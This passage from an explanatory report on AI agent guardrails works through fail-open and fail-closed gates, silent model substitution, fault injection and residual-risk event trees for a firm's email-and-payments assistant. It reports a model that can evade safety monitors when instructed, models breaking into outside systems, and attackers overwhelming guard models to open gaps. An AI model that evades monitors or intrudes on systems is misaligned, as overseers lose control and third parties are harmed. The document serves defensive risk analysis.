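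Only 834 of the judge's 927 replies (89.9%) were in the required format, and a fallback program had to extract the verdicts from the rest. If the firm's judge made formatting errors at the same rate and the gate blocked every action that got a malformed reply, it would stop about 10,000 legitimate actions a month, more than 12 times the 795 the firm can tolerate. Two other models that Park and colleagues tested always used the right format but caught fewer of the sensitive prompts.

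### Fail open and fail closed in real designs

OpenAI's Guardrails library, which adds checks around calls to a language model, fails open by default. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, when a check can't run, the library reports no violation and the request continues. The documentation confusingly calls this "Fail-Safe Mode". The stricter "Fail-Secure Mode" raises an error instead. The application must then stop, because if it catches the error and continues, it fails open again. OpenAI now directs readers of its old documentation site to the new one, but a firm should still check the version it has installed.

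The documentation's example of a failed check is an invalid model name. Suppose an engineer at the firm misspells the judge's name and leaves the default on. In the earlier test, the code check alone missed 80 of 400 violations, so at that rate about 98 of the month's 490 would get through. Until someone noticed the typo, the judge would simply appear to flag no violations.

Mend's *Error handling* describes a library with the same default, except that the result also records when a check fails to run. The application can then distinguish that failure from a check that ran and found nothing.

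*PolicyGuard* fails closed. It blocks the prompt if the judge times out, returns an error, or gives a reply that the software can't interpret. Park and colleagues argue that leaking a password is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. This makes sense when the developer can resend the prompt a minute later, but less sense for the firm's fraud warning, because the managing agent may pay the attacker while the warning is delayed.

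Refusing everything can also be dangerous for a robot that is already moving or gripping something. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate that checks a robot's actions against a mission its operator has signed. The gate rejects ordinary actions when its information is out of date, its registry returns an error or the checking program crashes. But a separate policy can authorise a few emergency actions in advance: stop moving, release dangerous force, return to a marked safe position, or call for human help. If the gate crashes, the robot must not execute the language model's commands directly.

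Emergency permissions also need conditions. In one early test, the mission policy allowed the robot to return to base but omitted the condition that its battery had to be low, so the gate accepted an action it should have refused. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. Their experiments tested attacks on the robot's mission rather than outages, so the emergency policy remains a design proposal.

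A gate can also request missing information. In *Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026), the gate marks each condition as satisfied, violated or unknown. It never permits an action while a condition is unknown, and instead either requests specific evidence or refers the case to a person. For example, before an agent makes a backup database the main one, it must show that the backup is up to date and that the old database can no longer accept changes. Repeated proof of the first condition doesn't satisfy the second.

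In 390 simulated trials, this gate completed 120 operations without causing harm. A version that refused whenever evidence was missing also caused no harm, but completed only 90. He and Yu constructed the scenarios themselves, so the counts don't predict performance in production, but they illustrate why the firm should try to get a missing answer before refusing an action.

### The availability calculation

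Suppose each of the gate's five outside services works 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If their outages are independent and every action needs all five, the probability that all five are working is:

0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995, or 99.5%

About 500 of the month's 100,000 actions therefore meet a broken gate (499 before rounding). If one in 200 is harmful, as in the firm's traffic overall, the two settings have these expected results:

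| Setting | Violations let through unchecked | Legitimate actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 2.5 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 497 |

The firm estimated that with every service working, there would be 12 missed violations and 755 false blocks a month, against limits of 15 and 795. Failing open would raise misses to about 14.5, just within their limit, but failing closed would raise false blocks to about 1,250, far above theirs. The firm could fail closed on every action and stay within the false-block limit only if each service worked about 99.992% of the time, which allows less than four minutes of downtime a month.

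The estimate of 2.5 is cautious, since one failed service rarely disables every check. If only the judge is down, the code check still stops four violations in five. The estimate of 497 is cautious too, because many actions don't need all five services. Sending an email, for example, doesn't need the payments ledger.

These figures favour failing open, but the calculation assumes that outages end and that harmful actions are no more common during them. The misspelt model name breaks the first assumption. An attacker can break the second by causing an outage and acting while it lasts. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that content a guard model inspects can exhaust the model. If an attacker got 20 forged invoices through during a single outage, the expected number of violations would rise from 2.5 to 22.5.

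**A shared provider** can make all five services fail together. If they always do, the gate is broken 0.1% of the time instead of 0.5%. Only 100 actions a month reach the gate while it is broken, but none of the five services is available for any of them. If the outages were independent, all five services would be down together only one time in a thousand trillion.

Sharing a provider also makes backups less useful. If each judge is down one time in 1,000, two with independent outages would both be down one time in a million, but two that always fail together would both be down one time in 1,000. Working judges can also make the same mistakes, which is a separate problem, so the firm should ask both where a backup judge runs and which model it uses. One advantage of sharing is that if the assistant's own model goes down with the judge, it can't propose new actions for the gate to check.

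### Silent failures

A service can appear to work while a different model from the one requested answers. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of his judges, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches of test cases. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was the log field naming the model that answered each call.

The substitute model judged 79% of the violations in the collection covering cloud credentials and software supply chains, but only 32% of those in the collection used to tune the rules. Yang draws no conclusion about the cause. For the firm, a similarly uneven substitution could leave an untested model handling the riskiest messages while a test on ordinary email finds nothing unusual.

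Model versions can differ considerably. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 violations, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a separate run. Yang attributes most of this gap to the version, but how he collected the verdicts also mattered. Two sets of verdicts recorded as coming from Sonnet 4.6 contained 6 and 76 false alarms on the same 379 harmless actions.

The firm should log which model answers each call, because the name in a configuration file may not identify the version. When Yang requested "deepseek-chat", all 1,638 calls went to a model called deepseek-v4-flash. The firm should treat a verdict from an untested version as missing. Before it accepts a new version, it should rerun its 400 test violations and a sample of legitimate actions.

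Faults can also arise in the gateway, the software that passes requests to one or more model providers. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, classify gateway failures by where they start and by whether ordinary monitoring detects them. A loud failure causes an error, a crash or a timeout. A silent one returns the web's standard code for success, HTTP 200, with damaged content. They document five failures:

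| Failure | Type | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged tool calls | Silent | The gateway gives two calls the same number, so the receiving software joins their parameters | Keep count across the whole reply |
| Mixed conversations | Silent | Simultaneous requests overwrite a shared history | Give each conversation its own copy |
| Retry storm | Loud | Every agent retries at the same moment and overloads the provider again | Lengthen and randomise the delays; stop calling a failing provider for a while |
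| Leaked request counter | Loud | Failed requests stay in the count until the gateway rejects everything | Make old counts expire |
| Blocking health check | Loud | The test of whether the gateway works freezes it | Run the slow part separately |

The mixed conversations are especially worrying for the firm. In Pandey and Singh's tests, the system preserved conversations almost perfectly with 5 simultaneous sessions, but the preservation rate fell to about 28% with 100. The model received fragments of other conversations, yet the system still reported every request as successful. A judge with the same fault could compare the plumber's invoice with someone else's payment history and return a readable verdict. The firm can attach an identifier to each action and reject any verdict whose identifier or supplier doesn't match, although this won't detect messages missing from the history.

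Five cases can't show how common each failure is, and two of these cases came from Pandey and Singh's own stress tests. They found no report about a model's behaviour that met their standard of evidence, although they list unannounced changes of model as a possible failure. Yang's log includes such a change.

### Choosing the failure mode for each action

The firm can decide what to do with each action by applying these rules in order:

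1. Check only the services that the action needs. If they all work, handle the action normally.
2. If the action has no outside effect, or someone can undo it before it does harm, let it proceed and check it before anything leaves the firm.
3. If the action is irreversible but can wait, hold it and try the service again.
4. If waiting could also cause serious harm, refer the action to a person who has another way to check the facts. Allow it automatically only if it is on a short list of emergency actions with fixed conditions.

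The earlier rule for comparing losses can help decide which actions can wait. Under that rule, blocking an ordinary email was better than sending it if the chance of harm was above about 1%. At a risk of one email in 200, or 0.5%, sending is better. But if the gate holds an email for only ten minutes and the delay costs £5 instead of £50, the threshold falls to 0.1% and holding is better. A short hold is therefore a better default for ordinary email than refusing it immediately or sending it unchecked.

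For the assistant, the rules give:

| Action | When a needed service fails |
|---|---|
| Draft an email | Proceed, and run the checks before sending |
| Send an ordinary email | Hold and retry |
| Pay the plumber £840 | Hold and retry for 15 minutes, then ask the head of finance |
| Warn the managing agent about fraud | Ask the head of finance to phone him immediately |
| Cancel a payment that the assistant scheduled today | Proceed, and tell the head of finance |
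| Report the outage to the head of finance | Proceed with a fixed message that contains no text from the model |

The last two actions are the firm's equivalents of stopping the robot and calling for help. Without the limit on cancellations, an attacker could use an outage to stop any supplier's payment.

Suppose that 300 of the 499 actions that meet a broken gate are drafts and lookups that can safely proceed. The other 199 are messages and payments, about 198 of them legitimate. If the services recover in time for 170 of the legitimate ones to go out within 15 minutes, the other 28 wait longer. The firm counts these 28 as false blocks, which brings the month's total to 783, within the limit of 795. As with its other limits, the firm should set the 15-minute allowance before measuring its outages.

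### Injecting faults

A tester has to break the gate's services deliberately to find out whether it follows this plan. The experiments by He and Yu are a useful model. They introduced the same faults at the same points for every version of their gate, and they recorded what happened to the simulated database separately from what the gate reported. The separate record matters because a harmful change can return a success message, and a completed change can lose its confirmation.

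The firm can use the same approach on a test copy of the assistant, with a simulated bank and mail server:

1. Write down the expected result for each service and each type of failure.
2. Restore the same starting state, then run one legitimate action, one violation and one emergency action without a fault.
3. Repeat the actions with the fault present before the check starts.
4. Repeat them with the fault between the check and the action, and again after the action takes effect but before its confirmation arrives.
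5. Compare the gate's log with the records of the simulated bank and mail server.
6. Restore the service and confirm that held actions resume once, with fresh checks.

He and Yu introduced changes just before the gate's final check, so their tests don't cover a change between that check and its effect. Step 4 adds that case. For the firm's design, the main expected results are:

| Injected fault | Expected result |
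|---|---|
| The judge is offline | The gate holds payments, drafting continues, and the head of finance gets an alert |
| The judge replies "SAFE" after the timeout | The gate ignores the late verdict |
| The judge's reply contains no verdict | The gate treats the verdict as missing |
| Someone misspells the judge's model name | The gate refuses to start |
| An untested model answers | The gate holds the action and logs the model's name |
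| The identity service returns permissions from five minutes ago | The gate rejects the reply if its maximum age is one minute |
| An engineer restores yesterday's ledger from a backup | The gate notices the older version number and holds all payments |
| A supplier's account number changes after the check | The payment tool rejects the old approval |
| The bank pays but its confirmation disappears | The assistant looks up the payment by its invoice key and doesn't pay again |
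| The judge fails while 100 agents are waiting | The agents retry at different times, and the queue clears after the judge recovers |
| The gate crashes | The payment and email tools refuse every call except the listed emergency actions |

The last row works only if the tools themselves hold the emergency list and its conditions, since the gate can't supply them after a crash. The tester should also keep ordinary traffic running for a while after each recovery, because a leaked request counter may take many failures to fill up. The firm should repeat the tests whenever it updates a guardrail library, in case the new version changed a default.

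## Estimating and accepting the residual risk

The firm has examined its policy, classifiers, dispatcher and dependencies separately, but whoever approves the assistant needs to know how much harm gets past all of them together. An event tree combines the results. Here, it starts with a harmful proposal from the assistant and follows that proposal through the safeguards, branching wherever one may work or fail.

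### An event tree for one month

A firm can draw the tree before it has any test results, using rough inputs, and replace them later. Suppose 5% of the month's 500 harmful actions fall in policy gaps and the gate fails open for 0.5% of the rest. A rule layer and a judge check what remains and jointly miss 1.25%:

| Branch | Harmful actions that reach it | Share that gets through | Number that gets through | Source of the share |
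|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gap | 500 | 5% | 25 | Invented |
| Gate fails open | 475 | 0.5% | 2.4 | Calculated from an invented 99.9% uptime for each service |
| Both layers miss | 472.6 | 1.25% | 5.9 | Yang's test on other traffic |
| All branches | 500 | 6.7% | 33.3 | |

The 500 is also invented, so only one number in the tree was measured. Yang measured it on sample actions written by people or language models, not on a firm's email and payments.

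Changing the last branch gives different totals:

| Last branch | Total that gets through |
|---|---|
| Rule layer and judge, as above | 33 |
| Two judges that jointly miss 5.2% | 52 |
| Perfect classifiers | 27 |
| Rule layer and judge, with five independent attempts at each violation | 56 |

The 27 from policy gaps matters most because it alone exceeds the firm's limit of 25. No classifier could bring this version of the assistant within that limit.

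False blocks must be counted separately. The 1.25% comes from pairing Yang's rule layer with Claude Opus as the judge, and Claude Opus raised false alarms on 16 of 379 harmless actions. At that rate, the judge alone would block about 4,200 of the firm's legitimate actions a month, more than four times the limit of 995.

### Why the result should be a range

Yang tested four pairings of the rule layer with a judge. Depending on the judge and on whether "review" counts as a stop, they jointly missed between 2 and 14 of the 560 violations. On the 87 violations from unfamiliar subjects, they missed between 1 and 7, or up to 8%. The other inputs are uncertain too. Here is the total when one input changes and the others stay as they were:

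| Input | Low case | Total | High case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gaps | 2%, as in the third version of the firm's policy | 19 | 12%, as in the first version | 68 |
| Gate failures | Nothing goes through unchecked | 31 | An attacker gets 20 extra violations through in one outage | 53 |
| Joint misses | 2 of 560 | 29 | 7 of 87 | 65 |

About 12 harmful actions get through if all three low cases hold, and about 117 if all three high cases hold. Reporting only the figure of 33 hides this roughly tenfold range.

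The share of harmful proposals that fall in policy gaps is the best thing to measure next, because it affects the total most and nobody has measured it. At two minutes a proposal, one person would need more than eight weeks to review 10,000 random proposals, and would find about 50 harmful ones. If 3 of those fell in policy gaps, the 95% interval for the share would still run from about 1% to 17%. The firm would learn more per hour by sampling more heavily where gaps are likely, such as first emails to new recipients, and weighting the results to match its traffic.

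The firm's later work provides new figures for all three shares of the residual risk. Under the third version of the policy, 10 harmful actions fall in gaps, almost none go through unchecked during outages, and the classifiers and dispatcher let through about 12. The new total is about 22, within the limit of 25. If the classifiers and dispatcher instead let through 21, the upper bound from the tests, the total would be 31, which is over the limit.

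Even if the average is exactly 22, the number will vary from month to month. If harmful actions get through independently of each other, more than 25 will get through in over one month in five. The firm therefore has to decide whether its limit applies to the average or to every month, and it chooses the average.

### From a count to a risk

A count treats a leaked phone number and a leaked diagnosis as equal. To describe the risk, the firm also needs to know how bad each harm is, whether anyone can undo it and who suffers it. Here is an invented breakdown of the 22:

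| Harm | Expected each month | Can the firm undo it? | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money goes to the wrong account | 0.3 | Rarely, once the bank has paid | The firm, and the supplier who waits for payment |
| A message reveals personal data | 15 | No | The person it describes |
| A message reveals business information | 5 | No | The firm and sometimes its customers |
| Other harmful sequences | 1.7 | Sometimes | Varies |

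Suppose 14 of the 15 personal-data messages reveal only a phone number and do £50 of harm each, while the other reveals someone's illness and does £5,000 of harm. The expected harm is £5,700 a month, and the medical message accounts for 88% of it. A classifier that catches only that message therefore reduces the harm by £5,000, while one that catches seven more phone numbers reduces it by £350.

Most of that £5,000 loss falls on someone like the new hire in Leeds, who gains nothing from the assistant, and not on the firm. If the firm adds her loss to its own, a saving on staff time can appear to cancel hers out. The firm should therefore report harm to outsiders and employees separately from harm to itself.

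### Choosing treatments

Treatments differ in what they change. A better classifier makes a violation less likely to get through, while a lower transfer cap reduces the loss from a wrong payment. Narrower permissions remove some harmful actions, including ones nobody has thought of. Delaying an action gives someone a chance to cancel it.

False blocks limit the choice. The policy's own prohibitions account for 200 a month, and the estimate for the classifiers, dispatcher and outages is 783. That makes 983, which leaves room for only 12 more. These are invented estimates for five treatments:

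| Treatment | Harmful actions that get through (22 now) | Extra false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that misses half as many violations | 16 | Unknown until tested |
| A daily cap of £1,000 instead of £2,000 | 22, but wrong payments cost less | 40 |
| No access to sickness records | 21 | 10 |
| A ten-minute delay on emails to unapproved recipients | 18, if senders cancel 4 | None |
| Human approval for any email about someone's health | 21 | Up to 300, if approval takes over 15 minutes |

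Removing access to sickness records barely changes the count, but it prevents the most harmful message in the breakdown. It also means staff will have to write about ten emails a month themselves. The firm chooses the removal and the delay, the two treatments it knows will fit within the limit on false blocks.

A delay helps only if somebody finds the problem before the delay ends. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI designed its new monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. An alert that took the full 30 minutes would be too late to stop an email held for ten minutes.

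The auditor that Cong and colleagues built added a median of 430 milliseconds per action on the retailer's marketing agent, which is fast enough, and cost about $0.0028 per action. It wrongly flagged 2.5% of compliant actions. If the assistant sends 20,000 emails a month to unapproved recipients, the auditor would cost about $56 and raise about 500 false alarms. Blocking the emails behind these false alarms would break the firm's limit, but warning senders during the delay would take only a moment of their attention.

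But the firm shouldn't count on the four cancellations yet, because senders may be as careless as the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts. The firm keeps 21 as its estimate until it has measured how often senders cancel.

Compute overhead can be much higher elsewhere. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

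### The dispute over numerical estimates

Supporters of numerical estimates can point to the tree, which showed that perfect classifiers wouldn't meet the limit. Nobody could have learned that from a register that rated every safeguard "strong". Using numbers also reveals disagreements, since two managers may both call a risk "low" when one means five leaks a month and the other means fifty.

Critics reply that such figures are falsely precise. Adaptive attackers can get through more often than the measured miss rate, and Yang describes his own results as "distributional" rather than worst-case. The figures also omit unknown hazards, which have no branch in the tree.

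OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that certain frontier training runs should not continue without structured safety documentation. The company's long-term aim is to make a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use. But it doubts that it can yet make one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring unplanned complexity.

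The critics seem right about the total. Nobody should tell a board that 33.3 harmful actions will get through next month. Their objection is weaker against using the tree to decide what to fix first, since a ranking can hold across very different scenarios. Here is how much two improvements would save in the rough tree:

| Improvement | Saved with one attempt per violation | Saved with five independent attempts |
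|---|---|---|
| Close half of the policy gaps | 12 | 12 |
| Halve the joint miss rate on each attempt | 3 | 14 |

Closing gaps is much better in one scenario and almost as good in the other, so a firm that doesn't know how persistent its attackers are can start with that with some confidence.

The firm can bound some losses without estimating probabilities. Suppose the gate allows payments to at most three new accounts a day, with a cap of £2,000 each. New accounts can then receive at most £6,000 a day, however clever the attacker, provided the conditions behind the cap hold. No similar bound exists for what an email might reveal, so the firm has to rely more on narrow permissions there.

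### How two developers state the remaining risk

The long safety documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 describe residual risk differently. Each document mixes evidence with judgement, and the reader has to separate the two.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives an overall rating of "very low, but not fully negligible" to the risk that a misaligned model would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's August 2026 report rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

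Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds this rating from numbered claims, many of which come with a likelihood in words. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about "very unlikely", based partly on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. How far that evidence justifies "very unlikely" is a judgement. Another claim is that the analysis has covered enough kinds of threat. The firm makes the same assumption when it leaves unknown hazards out of its tree.

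The report also lists reasons it could be wrong, for example that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer show increases in capability.

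Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that these reports "quantify risk", but phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" are hard to check against events. A reader also can't tell whether multiplying two such likelihoods should give "low" or "very low".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mostly compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and gives no overall level of remaining risk. It calls Astra "better aligned", partly because Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Readers can't tell from that ratio whether Astra received about 100 flags or 10,000.

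The overview also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. It is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instruct it to. The halved count of flags could therefore mean that Astra misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour is less visible. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, and the findings on evasion come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring.

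| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Experience with earlier models and tests of current ones | About half as many serious flags as the previous model, among other tests |
| Judgement | The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low | The model is better aligned, and its protections are enough for release |
| Admitted weakness | Task-based tests no longer register gains in capability | The model can sometimes evade monitors |

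For someone deciding whether to accept a risk, Anthropic's form is more useful because it commits the company to a level that others can dispute. For example, Anthropic claimed in the February report that catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and concluded that it did not adequately support this claim, citing significant problems with the rigour of the argument. The review did not show that the risk was high.

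OpenAI's comparisons are better for deciding whether to replace one model with the next. But a model can be safer than its predecessor and still not be safe enough, particularly if it can do more damage. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity.

### Who accepts the risk, and on what record

The head of finance owns the risk of wrong transfers and can accept it, but he has no authority over personal data, so the managing director accepts the total residual risk. The engineer who built the judge and the vendor that supplied its model provide evidence but don't sign the acceptance.

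OpenAI separates these roles too. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. An advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Sign-off is only a formality if nobody can refuse, and the company reports holding back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

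An outside review is useful only if readers know what the reviewer saw. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and that their review was fairly lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The firm should record the same details about anyone who reviews its assessment.

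The record should also include a dated list of corrections, because a small change in wording can alter what the evidence supports, and anyone who accepted a risk based on the earlier wording would want to know. For example, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

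With the evidence attached, the firm's statement could fit on a page:

> The assistant may handle email and payments for the next three months, without access to sickness records. We tested it on 400 violations and 10,000 legitimate actions. From the results, we expect about 21 harmful actions a month to get through, though the tests are consistent with as many as 30, and we expect about 993 false blocks a month. Staff estimated that the assistant proposes 500 harmful actions a month and that our policy permits about 10 of them, but nobody has measured either figure in live traffic. Most of the harmful actions that get through will be messages that reveal something about a person. We can't recall them, and that person bears the harm. We also expect a payment to the wrong account about once every three months, with a loss of up to £2,000 per account per day. This assessment does not cover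 attackers who adapt to the gate or harms that nobody has listed. The expected number of harmful actions is within our limit of 25, and we accept the chance that the true average is higher. The head of HR disagrees, because the harm falls on people who had no say. The managing director has signed this statement.

She could reasonably have refused, since the upper figure of 30 exceeds the limit. More testing wouldn't resolve this quickly, because at the same miss rate the firm would need more than 2,000 test violations to bring the upper figure within the limit, and it has 400. She could instead have approved a smaller deployment, such as one that sends email only to approved recipients.

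### When to reopen the decision

The acceptance holds only while the system and its traffic resemble those in the assessment. The firm lists five events that reopen it before the three months are up:

| Trigger | What may have changed | What the firm repeats |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | The possible harms, and the routes to the bank and mail server | The hazard analysis and the tests of action sequences |
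| Policy edit | What the text allows and forbids | The reviewed cases and the comparison of old and new rules |
| New model, prompt or context limit | Miss rates, false blocks, shared misses and routes | The 400 violations and a sample of legitimate actions |
| Incident | The estimates of frequency and severity | A search for similar cases, then the affected branch of the tree |
| Drift | The match between test cases and real traffic | A fresh sample of live actions |

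Scheduled reviews alone are too slow to keep up with model changes. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), but it issued the update on Claude Mythos Preview between two of them. The firm starts its own review when the model name in its log changes.

After an incident, the search for similar cases should go beyond the obvious places. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If the firm finds one leaked price list, it should treat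 one as the minimum number of leaks.

Drift is the hardest trigger to notice because nobody does anything to cause it. The firm can watch for it by tracking the number of blocks, which its estimates put at about 1,430 a month (478 violations and 955 legitimate actions). If blocks are independent, chance alone would rarely take the number outside 1,360 to 1,510. Real traffic comes in bursts, so the firm should widen that range once it has a few months of data. A fall to 1,000 might mean that attackers have lost interest or that the judge has stopped working, and rerunning the test violations would show which.

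The firm should count blocks separately for each route, because a normal total can hide a route with no blocks. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. This was an integration fault, not residual risk, but Anthropic might have found it much sooner with a monthly count of blocks on that route.
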